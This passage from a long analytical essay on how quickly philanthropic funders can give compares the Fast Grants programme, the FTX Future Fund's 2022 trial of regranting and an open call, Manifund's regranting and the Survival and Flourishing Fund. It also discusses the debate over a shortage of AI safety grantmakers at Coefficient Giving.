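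Funders can also shorten their approval procedures when they choose to. The National Science Foundation, another US research agency, sped up by letting its own staff make funding decisions. NIH couldn't do that, and its fastest money went through a separate programme to companies that could produce more tests (IFP's *How the NSF Moved Faster Than the NIH*). The Pandemic Fund fast-tracked $129 million for ten African countries during an mpox outbreak, and has since written standing rules for emergencies. Ordinary procedures at all three therefore included some steps that weren't strictly necessary, although those steps may prevent mistakes that are acceptable only when delay would lead to deaths.

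Evaluators find more time in an emergency, but they can't keep it up. The panels for the British call met every week from the end of March to the end of June. The reviewers had to judge research on a disease about which the evidence changed daily. They enjoyed being useful, but they grew tired and some became dissatisfied. The staff who ran the call were working from home and looking after their families. A foundation could copy the ten-day target in a normal year only if it hired enough people to meet it at a pace they could sustain.

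Other delays hardly changed, which limited the value of faster grants. Fast Grants funded several trials of existing drugs in the United States, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. More than a year into the pandemic, American researchers had completed trials of only ten drugs for COVID-19.

Donors also could not suddenly buy work that took years. Fast Grants had to rescue Addgene, a nonprofit that supplies biological materials to laboratories, after shutdowns left it badly short of money just as coronavirus researchers needed it. The founders of Fast Grants also say they did nothing to speed up the vaccines. The Moderna and BioNTech vaccines both used a stabilised version of the virus's spike protein, which existed in time because NIH had made three grants to the University of Texas at Austin before 2020.

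## The FTX Future Fund's 2022 trial of three ways to give

Fast Grants was responding to an emergency and could choose from thousands of working laboratories. Two years later, the FTX Future Fund tried to give almost as quickly in AI safety, biosecurity and other fields with few established organisations. It opened in late February 2022 with a team of four, led by Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The team planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion if they found enough good projects. Several AI safety funders give away $4 million to $6 million a year per staff member, and at that rate four people would give away $16 million to $24 million.

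The team therefore needed other people's time, and they treated the year as a test of ways to get it. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) compares three methods that the same small team used over the same few months. Funders seldom publish comparisons like this. The update covers staff time and disappointments as well as successes.

### How the methods worked

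For regranting, the team gave more than 100 outsiders budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars. About twenty people started in late February and the rest joined in early April, and they had until the end of September to spend the money. Regrantors found the projects, dealt with the recipients and judged the work. Staff then checked each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund warned regrantors that it was less likely to approve grants to organisations that similar funders already supported, because it wanted to find new organisations.

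Regrantors earned more for making more and better grants, and earned extra if the fund later chose to support a project they had found. At least 50 other people, called grant recommenders, could suggest grants through a short form but had no budgets. The team decided partly at random who took part in which version.

The open call gave anyone three weeks to apply. The team published a long list of projects they wanted to see, advertised it on Twitter and aimed to decide on most proposals within 14 days. *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022) explains that two people reviewed every application, and at least two more experts reviewed most of the funded ones.

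Staff also made grants to projects they already knew about. They didn't consider this part of the test, but it makes a useful comparison.

### What each method produced

By mid-June, less than four months after opening, the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million:

| | Regranting | Open call | Staff-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | 168 | 69 | 25 |
| Total | $31 million | $26 million | $73 million |
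| Average grant | $185,000 | $377,000 | $2.9 million |
| Grants under $50,000 | 110 | 6 | 3 |
| Share of money in grants of $500,000 or more | 74% | about 57% | 97% |

The team had moved about $26 million per member, counting a fifth person who had just joined, mainly by making very large grants themselves. Three of these grants, to Longview Philanthropy ($15 million), the Centre for Effective Altruism (about $14 million) and the vaccine developer HelixNano ($10 million), together exceeded the total of all 168 regrants. Longview planned to use its $15 million for grants of its own, so its staff took over the work of evaluating them. The team had expected other funders to support most of the best staff-led projects anyway, and still thought so in June. Staff-led grants may therefore have made the least difference of the three methods, even though they moved the most money.

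About 40% of the way through the main trial, regrantors had used less than 31% of the money set aside for them. More than half had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more. If there were 100 regrantors, fewer than 50 made all 168 grants. The others may have been busy with their jobs, or they may have looked for projects and found none good enough. A funder would draw very different conclusions from a shortage of regrantors' time than from a shortage of good projects, but the update doesn't distinguish between the two.

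Most of the regrants went to projects the team thought it would not otherwise have known about. Yet the team would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, even without giving much weight to the regrantor's opinion. Regrantors therefore seem to have helped mainly by knowing about more projects, and less by judging them differently. One regrantor read a paper on biological weapons by a law student, Braden Leach, and offered to fund him to work on biosecurity. Leach had another job offer that was about to expire. The fund approved $175,000 within 24 hours, and he accepted the grant.

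The open call drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 4%. The first reviewers scored 20% of the applications at 6 or more out of 10, and the fund supported 18% of those, which made up about 61 of the 69 grants. The team could have rejected the other 1,360 or so applications after that first score and lost only about eight grants. Instead, they spent a lot of time debating borderline cases. The first scores probably influenced the final decisions, so this doesn't prove that the first reviewers were right.

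Regranting took less than half as much of the team's time per dollar as the open call. The average regrant was also about half the size of the average open-call grant, so each one took less than a quarter as much time. The team expected the gap to widen because much of the time spent on regranting had gone into setting up the programme.

The team had also hoped the open call would attract more new founders, particularly technology entrepreneurs who cared about these problems but hadn't yet worked on them. Most of the promising applications came instead from people already in these fields or in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Some applicants asked for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars, but the team wanted projects that would start small and grow once they had shown results.

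This is some evidence that a field can't quickly absorb a large sum just because a donor advertises it. But one commenter on the update pointed out that three weeks is a very short time to plan an organisation, especially for someone with a full-time job. Another commenter, who already had links to effective altruism, didn't hear about the fund until mid-April, after the call had closed. A year-long call might have found more founders.

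### Doubts about the comparison

Each of the three methods was used to find projects from a different source. Staff chose organisations they knew, regrantors had to look for new ones, and applicants to the open call proposed their own projects. A fair comparison would have required the team to assign similar projects to different methods, which is hard when the methods exist partly to find different projects.

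The comparison of staff time also leaves out the time spent by people outside the fund. The fund had more than a dozen outside advisers, and Beckstead acknowledged a lot of help from Open Philanthropy. If regrantors spent 20 hours on each grant, which is only a guess, they spent 3,360 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. Applicants may have spent much more. At a guess of 10 hours each, the 1,700 applications took 17,000 hours, or almost 250 for every grant made from them. Regranting would still look better on those figures, but it would take more time than it seemed to the fund's own team.

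The team saved time by giving most rejected applicants no explanation, which annoyed many of them. Beckstead said that giving detailed feedback to more than 1,600 people would significantly reduce what the fund achieved that year. John Maxwell, who had worked at the recruitment company TripleByte, suggested its faster method, in which interviewers ticked boxes to insert prewritten advice into an email. This took about 30 seconds per candidate. At that rate, answering all the rejected applicants would have taken about 14 hours, plus the time to write the advice. It could have been worthwhile in a field short of good proposals, because some of those applicants would presumably have come back with better ones.

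The fund was also judging its own work after only a few months. It listed seven aims for regranting and said it was too early to tell about three of them, including whether the new projects were any good. The team estimated that their other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour as the open call, but this was an impression. They calculated expected benefits for only a minority of grants, mainly those they disagreed about.

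Parker Whitfill, another commenter, suggested two ways to get better evidence. The fund could compare projects just above and just below the funding line a few years later, and it could use the random element in its choice of regrantors to learn what makes a good one. It already had the scores and randomisation needed for these comparisons. It planned a more systematic review of regranting in October 2022, but it doesn't seem to have published one before its money disappeared.

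### The collapse of FTX

FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The FTX Future Fund team resigned and wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute, the fund had never disclosed the size of its endowment. Recipients therefore couldn't tell whether it had set aside cash for their grants or was relying on FTX to keep sending money. At least 20 researchers at leading universities had won grants of more than $100,000 each. Some researchers never received the money they expected, and others tried to return theirs before a court could order them to.

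Anyone who had received money faced a possible claim from FTX's creditors. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had until November 2024 to bring claims in the United States, with exceptions such as recipients who had agreed to extend the deadline. Effective Ventures' *EV updates* reports that the charity, which then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, paid the estate $26.8 million in settlements, all that it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. An organisation that had used such a grant to hire people quickly could owe the full amount after paying their salaries.

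Small recipients were at less risk of having to return their money. The *FTX Examiner Report*, which a court commissioned in 2024, covers more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. The estate's lawyers had recovered about $70 million without going to court, and concluded that pursuing the smallest recipients would probably cost more than it brought in. Many of the 110 regrants under $50,000 probably fell into that group.

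Even so, the uncertainty stopped some work at once. One grantee, who describes her experience in *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite*, had received $33,000 to find and train research analysts, and stopped the project when the rumours began. She could do this easily because she was a freelancer with savings and other clients. She later tried for months to return the fifth of the grant she hadn't spent, but got no reply from the estate. Another recipient she knew had quit a job and moved to another country, assuming the money would last.

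The loss of the Future Fund left the field with few large funders. Open Philanthropy, another main funder, paused most of its grants for work on the long-term future just when many researchers needed a new source of salary. It kept its existing promises and still considered urgent requests. It also invited applications from people the Future Fund had left unpaid, and eventually gave $753,162 to help individual recipients change careers, while supporting affected organisations separately.

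Fortune (2022) reports that the board of Our World in Data, a website that publishes statistics on global problems, turned down a grant from the fund after carrying out due diligence. The site went without the money but avoided any later claim for its return.

A slower fund would have promised less and left fewer people without the funding they expected, but it would also have paid for less research. A donor can reduce the risk without giving more slowly by selling enough assets to cover a grant before promising it. This would protect recipients when an honest donor's shares lose most of their value, which is the more likely danger for researchers who depend on money from AI companies. It would not have made FTX's stolen money safe for recipients to keep.

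### Manifund's smaller programme

Manifund, the regranting platform with one staff member, grew out of a nonprofit that its founders set up to receive a $500,000 grant from the Future Fund. It has run a regranting programme for AI safety since 2023. Its website, *Where regrantors give*, lists every grant with the regrantor's name and reasons, whereas the Future Fund kept its list of regrantors private.

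| | Future Fund, to mid-June 2022 | Manifund, April 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | over 100 | about 13 |
| Grants | 168 | 146 |
| Total | $31 million | $2.0 million |
| Average grant | $185,000 | $14,000 |
| Share of budget used | under 31% | about 95% |

Manifund's regrantors used nearly all their money, but they had smaller budgets and more time. They also gave more than half of it to eight projects, some well known in the field. Five regrantors together gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society could handle very advanced AI. One regrantor, Marius Hobbhahn, gave $25,000, about half of his remaining budget, to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums and a conference venue. He said he had meant the money for individuals researching AI deception. He may have thought Lightcone was a better use of it, but regrantors who specialise in a narrow topic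 could also run out of people to fund.

The best argument for the programme is that it sometimes reaches people before other funders do. In 2023, Evan Hubinger and three other regrantors gave $143,000 to a team that wanted to study how the internal structure of neural networks develops during training. Hubinger had mentored the team's leader, Jesse Hoogland, so he already knew things about him that an ordinary funder would have had to find out. The team became Timaeus, a research organisation that has since published many papers. In *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, Richardson thinks the team would probably have found other money eventually, including the $500,000 it later received from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that the regrants let it start several months earlier. The founders of Fast Grants made a similar claim about some of their projects.

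Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* puts a much higher value on that grant. Timaeus has since merged with Resolution, which won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund calculates that if its $143,000 had been an investment, it would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has budgeted for regranting so far. This counts a later funder's grant as a benefit, but the $160 million is a cost, and it reflects one funder's opinion of what the merged organisation will achieve. Manifund also chose Timaeus as an example after seeing which of its 331 grants had done well. Richardson, who works at Manifund, likewise picked the Timaeus grant as one of three "awesome" ones, in a review meant to include some poorer fits as well. A regrantor who helped fund another of the three rates that grant less highly than Richardson does.

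Joel Becker was one of Manifund's first regrantors and expected his large professional network to be his main advantage. In *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, he writes that only one of his eight grants came from asking that network for recommendations. But three people asked for money only because he prompted them. One was Robert Long, who received $7,200 for five weeks of research on whether AI systems could be conscious. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million.

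Becker also worries that a regrantor's later grants will be much worse than the early ones, because one person hears about only a limited number of good projects. If so, a funder can expand regranting by adding regrantors, but not by giving each one much more money. Manifund's regrantors gave away about $154,000 each in the 2025 programme, so giving away $100 million at that rate would take about 650 people. Several of Manifund's regrantors are senior AI safety researchers, who give up other work or free time to make grants.

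Manifund hopes to raise $5 million for 2026, about half a percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety this year. It is asking employees of AI companies to fund part of their own regranting budgets, which would make the programme less dependent on any single donor. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that most donor-advised funds give only to established charities, so their donors can't easily pay an independent researcher. Because Manifund is a charity, it can receive the money, sign an agreement with the researcher and pay them.

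## The reported shortage of AI safety grantmakers

The Future Fund and Manifund supplemented their small teams by having people outside them help with grantmaking. Open Philanthropy considered doing this in 2015, when it had far more money than its staff could grant, but decided to hire more staff first. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is the largest funder of AI safety, and its grantmakers say there are still too few of them.

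### Hiring before giving

In 2014 Good Ventures gave about $15 million to GiveWell's top charities and another $8 million on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. It hoped eventually to give hundreds of millions a year. *Should the Open Philanthropy Project be Recommending More/Larger Grants?* (Karnofsky, 2015) explained why Open Philanthropy wasn't yet trying to close that gap.

The team could have given more immediately by vetting each grant less thoroughly or by finding regrantors. Karnofsky wasn't sure this would be a mistake, but expected it to take more time than it first appeared. Any grant can change how outsiders see a funder, and recipients soon want to know whether their grant will be renewed. Karnofsky also doubted that the team's gut instincts gave it much of an advantage over other rich donors.

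A specialist who knew one field well could eventually recommend large sums with little supervision. Chloe Cockburn, the first specialist Open Philanthropy hired for this kind of role, believed she could fairly easily find tens of millions of dollars in good grants in criminal justice reform. But Open Philanthropy had to commit several years and many millions of dollars to a field to attract someone like her, so a bad hire could waste a lot of money. Karnofsky therefore chose to hire slowly, and guessed that this would reduce giving for a few years.

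Karnofsky's forecast started from five fields in US policy. If each field had one program officer recommending tens of millions of dollars a year, the total could exceed $100 million a year. Four categories of work on that scale, with about 20 program officers in total, would exceed $400 million a year. Karnofsky thought this was probably a substantial underestimate and could easily imagine more than $1 billion a year.

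Giving did reach that level. Between 2014 and its name change in November 2025, Coefficient Giving directed more than $4 billion, or roughly $350 million a year (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a total of over $1 billion for 2025, more than 50% above the year before. That took a staff of about 180, by Reich's count, though many aren't program officers.

Karnofsky also saw a good chance that Open Philanthropy would have more opportunities than money within five to ten years. Alexander Berger, who wrote the 2025 letter, says that Coefficient's fields as a whole now have more opportunities than money. Its AI staff say they have too few people to place the money available to them. Both claims can be true because global health has large charities that can take large sums without much new investigation, and AI safety has few.

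Grantmakers weren't always the main shortage in AI safety. In 2017 all donors gave the field about $9 million, according to 80,000 Hours. Berger writes that Coefficient's early AI safety grants suffered from a lack of talented people and clear strategy. By early 2025 Coefficient thought that researchers had enough promising directions to pursue and that progress depended mainly on money and talent.

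### What grantmakers said in 2026

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. Hazell called this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs would raise the estimate to 70 to 90. If the field gives $1 billion this year, each of the 30 to 60 has to place an average of $17 million to $33 million.

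The best direct evidence for a shortage of grantmakers comes from Julian Hazell, who worked at Coefficient for two and a half years and left with plans to join Astralis Foundation, a smaller funder. At Coefficient, he regularly saw proposals that seemed good enough to fund get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to evaluate them properly.

Hazell also thinks hiring grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when someone can find and check projects for them. If so, a funder's budget depends partly on the size of its staff. Observers may also think a donor is choosing to wait when the donor is holding back because the staff is small.

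Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, made a similar case in May in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient often hires fewer people in a round than it planned to. Muehlhauser wrote that the millions each additional hire would have granted usually sit in an account for another year.

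The loss from a missing grantmaker is therefore smaller than $30 million. Suppose the money waits a year, earns 5% after inflation, and has a 10% chance of being lost or coming too late to matter. It is then worth about $28.4 million on average, a loss of $1.6 million. If the chance is 30%, the loss is about $8 million. How badly Coefficient needs another grantmaker depends heavily on how soon its staff expect transformative AI. A shortage that lasts for years does more harm than a single year's delay.

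Both posts encouraged people to become grantmakers, which was a reason to stress the shortage. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice charity, says other large funders have told it the same thing. But Coefficient is the charity's main funder, and a former Coefficient employee wrote the charity's career review, relying partly on interviews with Coefficient's staff. Hazell's account is more believable because it includes things a recruiter might leave out. He wrote that Coefficient had probably hired too slowly, and that the work was largely invisible and sometimes frustrating.

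None of these accounts includes the number of good proposals that were waiting or how long they had waited. Coefficient could publish both numbers without naming any applicant, and they would be much better evidence than its staff's impressions.

### Why active grantmaking takes longer

Even a grantmaker who only judges applications does more than accept or reject them. Hazell describes asking applicants to change their budgets, suggesting people to hire, and making the second half of a grant depend on results. He spent about a third of his time on other work, such as advising recipients and training colleagues.

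In active grantmaking, the grantmaker first has to learn who is already working on a problem and design an organisation to fill the gap. The right founder may already have a good job. 80,000 Hours reports that one grantmaker travelled abroad to persuade a researcher to leave a company and help run an AI safety organisation. The founder may also need help with hiring and planning before there is a proposal to fund.

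In a hypothetical case, a grantmaker spends 200 hours studying a field and comes up with three ideas for organisations. They then spend 150 hours looking for a founder for each idea, and half the searches succeed. That is 650 hours for an average of 1.5 proposals, or about 433 hours per proposal. Each proposal also needs the 60 hours of investigation that an ordinary grant does, so an active grant takes nearly 500 hours. A grantmaker with 1,200 hours a year could make 20 ordinary grants or between two and three active ones. The active grants would have to be about eight times as large to move the same amount of money.

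New organisations usually start small. In Coefficient Giving's experience, they take far more work per dollar at first but can use much more money later. In 2019, Coefficient first gave $250,000 to what became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was then a side project with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now trains around 100 people at a time, several times a year. Berger warned in March that, because of this delay, Coefficient's AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026.

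The case for hiring many more grantmakers therefore depends on how often active grantmaking succeeds. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post argued that Coefficient seemed to have plenty of money and few strong applicants. If so, more people to judge applications would help little, and some grantmakers might do more good by running projects themselves. The commenter thought building a field was usually hard and wanted much stronger evidence that a funder could create good organisations.

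Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, much of it with founders from outside Coefficient's usual circles. He accepts that founders are scarce too, but says grantmakers can find more by spending more time looking. The grantmaker shortage he describes is therefore partly a shortage of founders, which he expects grantmakers to relieve. Hazell says many of the best examples are too sensitive to publish. The published ones mostly describe searches that worked, so readers can't tell from them how many failed.

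### Scott Alexander's five organisations

The blogger Scott Alexander asked why any money should be sitting in an account. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo and METR, which study dangerous abilities or behaviour in AI systems; MATS, which trains researchers; and Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI. He said he hadn't thought carefully about the list and meant it only to show that such organisations exist.

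Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people temporarily to evaluate grants. They look into applicants for a month or two and then move millions of dollars to organisations that seem good and short of money. He argued that either this works and Coefficient should be able to do it too, or it doesn't work and the fund does harm and should stop. He disclosed that he sometimes evaluates grants for the fund, and its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists him among that year's evaluators.

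Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a group that Coefficient likes might still need money:

| Why the group still needs money | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| It wants to depend less on Coefficient, and other donors have less to give | Money from other donors |
| It could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's funding bar | Projects above the bar |
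| It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient can't recheck every recipient every few months | Grantmakers' time |
| It is waiting for Coefficient to consider a renewal or a larger grant | Grantmakers' time |

He added that Alexander might not have heard about a large new grant. Another commenter noted that Coefficient had already funded almost all of the five organisations, most of them within the past year.

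Only the reasons in the last two rows involve a shortage of grantmakers. If most of the five organisations fell under the second row, hiring more people would not get them the money unless Coefficient also lowered its bar. Muehlhauser's reply explains how Alexander could be wrong, but it doesn't show that he is, because Muehlhauser didn't say how common each reason was.

The reply offers a way out of Alexander's dilemma about the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund can do good by giving organisations a second source of money, even if its method wouldn't suit a much larger funder. Muehlhauser also said that the fund's evaluators nearly always respond to applications, while his new hires would probably spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking. Private information made him doubt some of the fund's choices, and he wondered whether its evaluators would have decided differently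 with more time. One commenter suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant, which could save the evaluators a lot of guessing.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund divides its money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* describes a system that lets evaluators disagree. Each evaluator estimates how much good the first dollar to an applicant would do and how quickly the benefit would fall as the applicant received more. Tallinn makes similar estimates of the value of giving money through each evaluator. The evaluators discuss the applicants and revise their numbers. Software then divides the money in small steps, assigning each step to the use with the highest estimated value. Tallinn can adjust the result.

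Suppose one evaluator, Ana, thinks the first dollar to a small research group would do 10 units of good, and another, Ben, thinks it would do none. Both think the first dollar to a larger charity would do 6. A panel that averaged their scores would rank the charity first, by 6 to 5. Under the fund's system, the research group gets money from Ana's share until she thinks its next dollar would do less than 6 units of good. As at Fast Grants, a group needs only one enthusiastic evaluator to get funding.

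The software also creates an imaginary evaluator whose preferences are the average of everyone's. In 2025 this imaginary evaluator directed $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total, and the twelve real evaluators directed the rest, about $2.6 million each. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts 89 recipients and classifies about 86% of the money as AI funding. About $9.7 million of the total was in matching pledges, which recipients can collect only if other donors give too.

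If each part-time evaluator handled $2.6 million, Coefficient would need almost 400 of them to distribute $1 billion. But Tallinn's budget probably limited the fund's evaluators more than their time did. The fund had expected to distribute only $10 million to $20 million that year, and the same twelve people handled more than that. Three of them directed a total of almost $14 million, when the fund had planned $2 million to $4 million for their part of the round.

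The fund recommended $1.1 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, and its published list doesn't include Apollo. These grants don't show whether Alexander's five organisations could use $10 million each. An evaluator can easily judge that a well-known organisation deserves another few hundred thousand dollars, but would find it harder to judge whether the organisation can double its staff.

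The process also takes longer than Alexander's month or two of investigation. A full round takes six to eight months, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. To reduce the wait, a separate group of trusted people can award *speculation grants*, which usually reach the recipient within a month of approval. An applicant must normally win one before the main evaluators will consider the proposal, which also reduces the number of proposals they have to read.

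### How many grantmakers a field needs

Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post tried to check whether there was a shortage. They guessed that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and 50 of them make grants, or one grantmaker for every 28 workers. Many of the workers are at companies or government institutes and don't depend on grants. If an average organisation has ten people, each grantmaker is responsible for about three organisations, which doesn't sound like too many.

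A Coefficient grantmaker, replying in a personal capacity, said that 1,400 was probably too low. They thought a better comparison would count the people who could work on AI safety if funded, because grantmakers help bring people into the field. They added that some renewals are quick but others involve long discussions about strategy and hiring. The commenter wasn't convinced, and replied that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some grantmakers should do other work.

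The ratio of workers to grantmakers is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Someone replying to Hazell put the number of workers at about 1,000. Using that figure, the guess of 1,400, and Hazell's range for grantmakers, the ratio could be anywhere from 17 to 47 workers per grantmaker. Nobody has shown what the right ratio would be in a field that is trying to grow quickly. Another commenter thought fields such as space technology had more grantmakers per specialist because of their long applications and strict audits, so the difference may only reflect more paperwork.

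Dollars per grantmaker is a more informative measure, but it doesn't show a clear limit either. Coefficient's grantmakers could presumably give money away as fast as the Future Fund's team did by making a few very large grants, though this would disadvantage small or unfamiliar applicants.

### Rejected applicants

Alexander had earlier asked Hazell why funders couldn't hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for charities like these. Hazell answered that Coefficient had little trouble attracting young applicants but much more trouble finding people with six or more years' experience who knew AI safety, could manage others and could plan a programme. Funders were also cautious about new grantmakers because a busy manager may struggle to catch their mistakes in time, whereas a researcher's work can go through review before anyone uses it.

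Alexander thought that recruiting posts should make this clear, so that thousands of people didn't waste time applying. Muehlhauser only partly agreed with Hazell. He named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired during or soon after their studies and who had directed a lot of funding within eighteen months. But the team could take on only so many beginners before it needed more managers. A commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

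Coefficient extended the deadline for the jobs because it had too few applications, and ended up with more than 1,500. A commenter posted Coefficient's rejection email as proof that the shortage was imaginary and accused such organisations of playing status games. The number of applicants is weak evidence against a shortage, because few of them may have known much about AI safety. According to the email, successful candidates had meaningful experience in AI safety or a related field, proposed good projects, and reasoned well about uncertain choices.

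Coefficient's hiring bar may be too high. Muehlhauser wrote that it doesn't automatically hire the runner-up when its first choice declines, partly because managers' time is also scarce. If a senior grantmaker who moves $60 million a year had to spend a quarter of their time supervising a new colleague, the funder would lose $15 million of the senior person's grants. If the newcomer moved $30 million, their grants would need to be only half as good per dollar for the funder to break even. On these invented figures, Coefficient should hire many people it now turns down. It should still be careful about candidates who might fund something harmful, because that could be worse than leaving the money unspent.

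In 2015, Coefficient Giving worried publicly that Lewis Bollard, a couple of years out of law school, lacked the experience to lead its work on farm animals. Bollard still leads that work, which Coefficient now credits with improving the lives of more than 3 billion animals. The early doubts were a poor guide in this case, but Berger chose the example because it turned out well, so it doesn't show how an average inexperienced hire would do.

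Pay is another obstacle. Some of the people Coefficient wants could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company, and may expect to do as much good there. Coefficient doesn't plan to match those salaries but was considering raising its own. In 2025 it lost three of its longest-serving AI strategists, Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith. It had roughly 180 staff and planned to hire about 70 people across all its work in 2026.

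Few programmes train grantmakers. 80,000 Hours names the Astra Fellowship, which has included some related projects, and a programme run by the charity Ambitious Impact. Commenters on Muehlhauser's post suggested letting candidates who were nearly hired make very small grants, then giving larger budgets to those who did well. Ten grants averaging $5,000 would risk at most $50,000, so this would be a cheap way to test someone's judgement. But the results would take time to appear, and someone senior would have to review them.

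Another commenter asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less. Someone replied that funders across the field were already checking grants less rigorously than a year earlier, but stressed that this was only an impression.

### The rise in Coefficient's giving

By September, Coefficient had made checking less an official policy. Its AI safety spending had also grown very quickly, though published totals cover different kinds of work:

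| Work covered | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants by the technical AI safety team | $46 million | $157 million | Not published |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| AI safety, definition not given | Not published | Over $400 million | Over $1 billion planned |
| AI grants with Good Ventures' money only | Not published | Not published | About $1 billion expected |
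| All causes | About $650–700 million | Over $1 billion | About $2 billion expected |

The second row, from Coefficient Giving's September statement, is the only one with comparable AI figures for all three years. The third comes from 80,000 Hours, which got its 2025 figure privately from Coefficient. The gap between $351 million and $400 million may come from AI policy grants, which the narrower description doesn't mention. The fourth row is Muehlhauser's forecast from May, when he also expected to place additional money for other donors. In the last row, the 2024 figure is estimated from the growth Berger reported, and the 2026 figure comes from *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

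Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August, slightly more than in the whole of 2025 by the same definition. Its clearest example of the faster process, with shorter investigations and fewer approvals, is the $10 million grant it approved in 12 days for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, so nobody had to spend long investigating his ability. An unknown founder would probably have waited longer.

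Grants also got much larger. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for AI safety, biosecurity and related risks date from this year. The grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, together with Tsimerman's, total about $308 million, almost a third of the year's expected total. Redwood had received $36 million only last November, according to Smith. A grantmaker can give a known recipient much more money with little extra investigation.

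Staff growth can't explain most of the increase unless hiring has sped up sharply. By Hazell's count, the programme staff who work on AI and other catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in the three years to the end of 2025, or about 26% to 36% a year. AI safety commitments, as defined in the second row, are on course to grow by 185% in 2026. If the staff has kept growing at its earlier rate, each grantmaker is committing more than twice as much money as last year. Staff size therefore limited how much Coefficient could give while keeping grants as small and checking them as thoroughly as before, but it never set a fixed limit on giving.

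Coefficient Giving can be short of staff time even while giving much faster, because new organisations need a lot of its staff's attention before they can use a large grant. It also says it turns down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on the work it considers most important.

These totals don't show how much the faster process mattered, because several other things changed at about the same time. Good Ventures wanted to spend more. Coefficient's leaders now expected transformative AI sooner, and they wanted organisations to grow before new donors arrived. With a larger budget, Coefficient could have offered its existing recipients more money even if it had kept every old approval step. Greater urgency could also have led staff to accept weaker evidence without any formal change.

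The technical team's record comes closest to a comparison, because the team simplified approvals for its open call in 2025 while other teams were still considering doing so. Its giving rose to 3.4 times the previous year's level. If its grants are part of the broader total in the second row, the rest of that total rose to only 1.6 times its earlier level, from $122 million to $194 million. But the technical team was also recovering from a slow 2024, and its call produced most of the new proposals at a time when better AI models were making experiments easier. Any of these factors could explain its faster growth. Coefficient could narrow this down by publishing how long decisions typically took before and after the team simplified approvals, separately for renewals and new applicants.

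Coefficient hadn't published a newer AI safety total by mid-November. Since September, it has announced that it appointed Joe Huston to lead its work with other donors and expand its tailored advice to major philanthropists. The team he took over had already grown from two people to ten. If the team persuades Anthropic's newly rich employees to fund AI safety through Coefficient, Coefficient's existing AI safety grantmakers will have to find grants for that money too.

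## Reputation and tolerance of risk inside foundations

Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, but the donors decide whether to fund them. In June 2024, when Coefficient was still called Open Philanthropy, its main donor, Good Ventures, withdrew from several kinds of work that the staff had been recommending, and having more grantmakers could not have kept those grants funded.

### Failure, harm and embarrassment

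A donor may turn down a promising project because it could fail and waste their money, because it could do harm, or because it could embarrass them. These refusals look the same from outside, but two hypothetical changes would help distinguish them. A donor worried only about wasting money would back the project if someone else covered the whole cost, and one worried only about embarrassment would back it if they could pay in secret. A donor who would still refuse under both conditions probably expects the project to do harm.

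| Fear | Example | What the donor stands to lose | What can reduce the fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | A new vaccine doesn't work | The grant | Judging many grants together |
| Harm | A virus study teaches someone to make a weapon | Nothing personally, perhaps, but the damage has no upper limit | Expert checks before paying |
| Embarrassment | A newspaper mocks research on shrimp | Time, standing and political influence | A donor who minds less |

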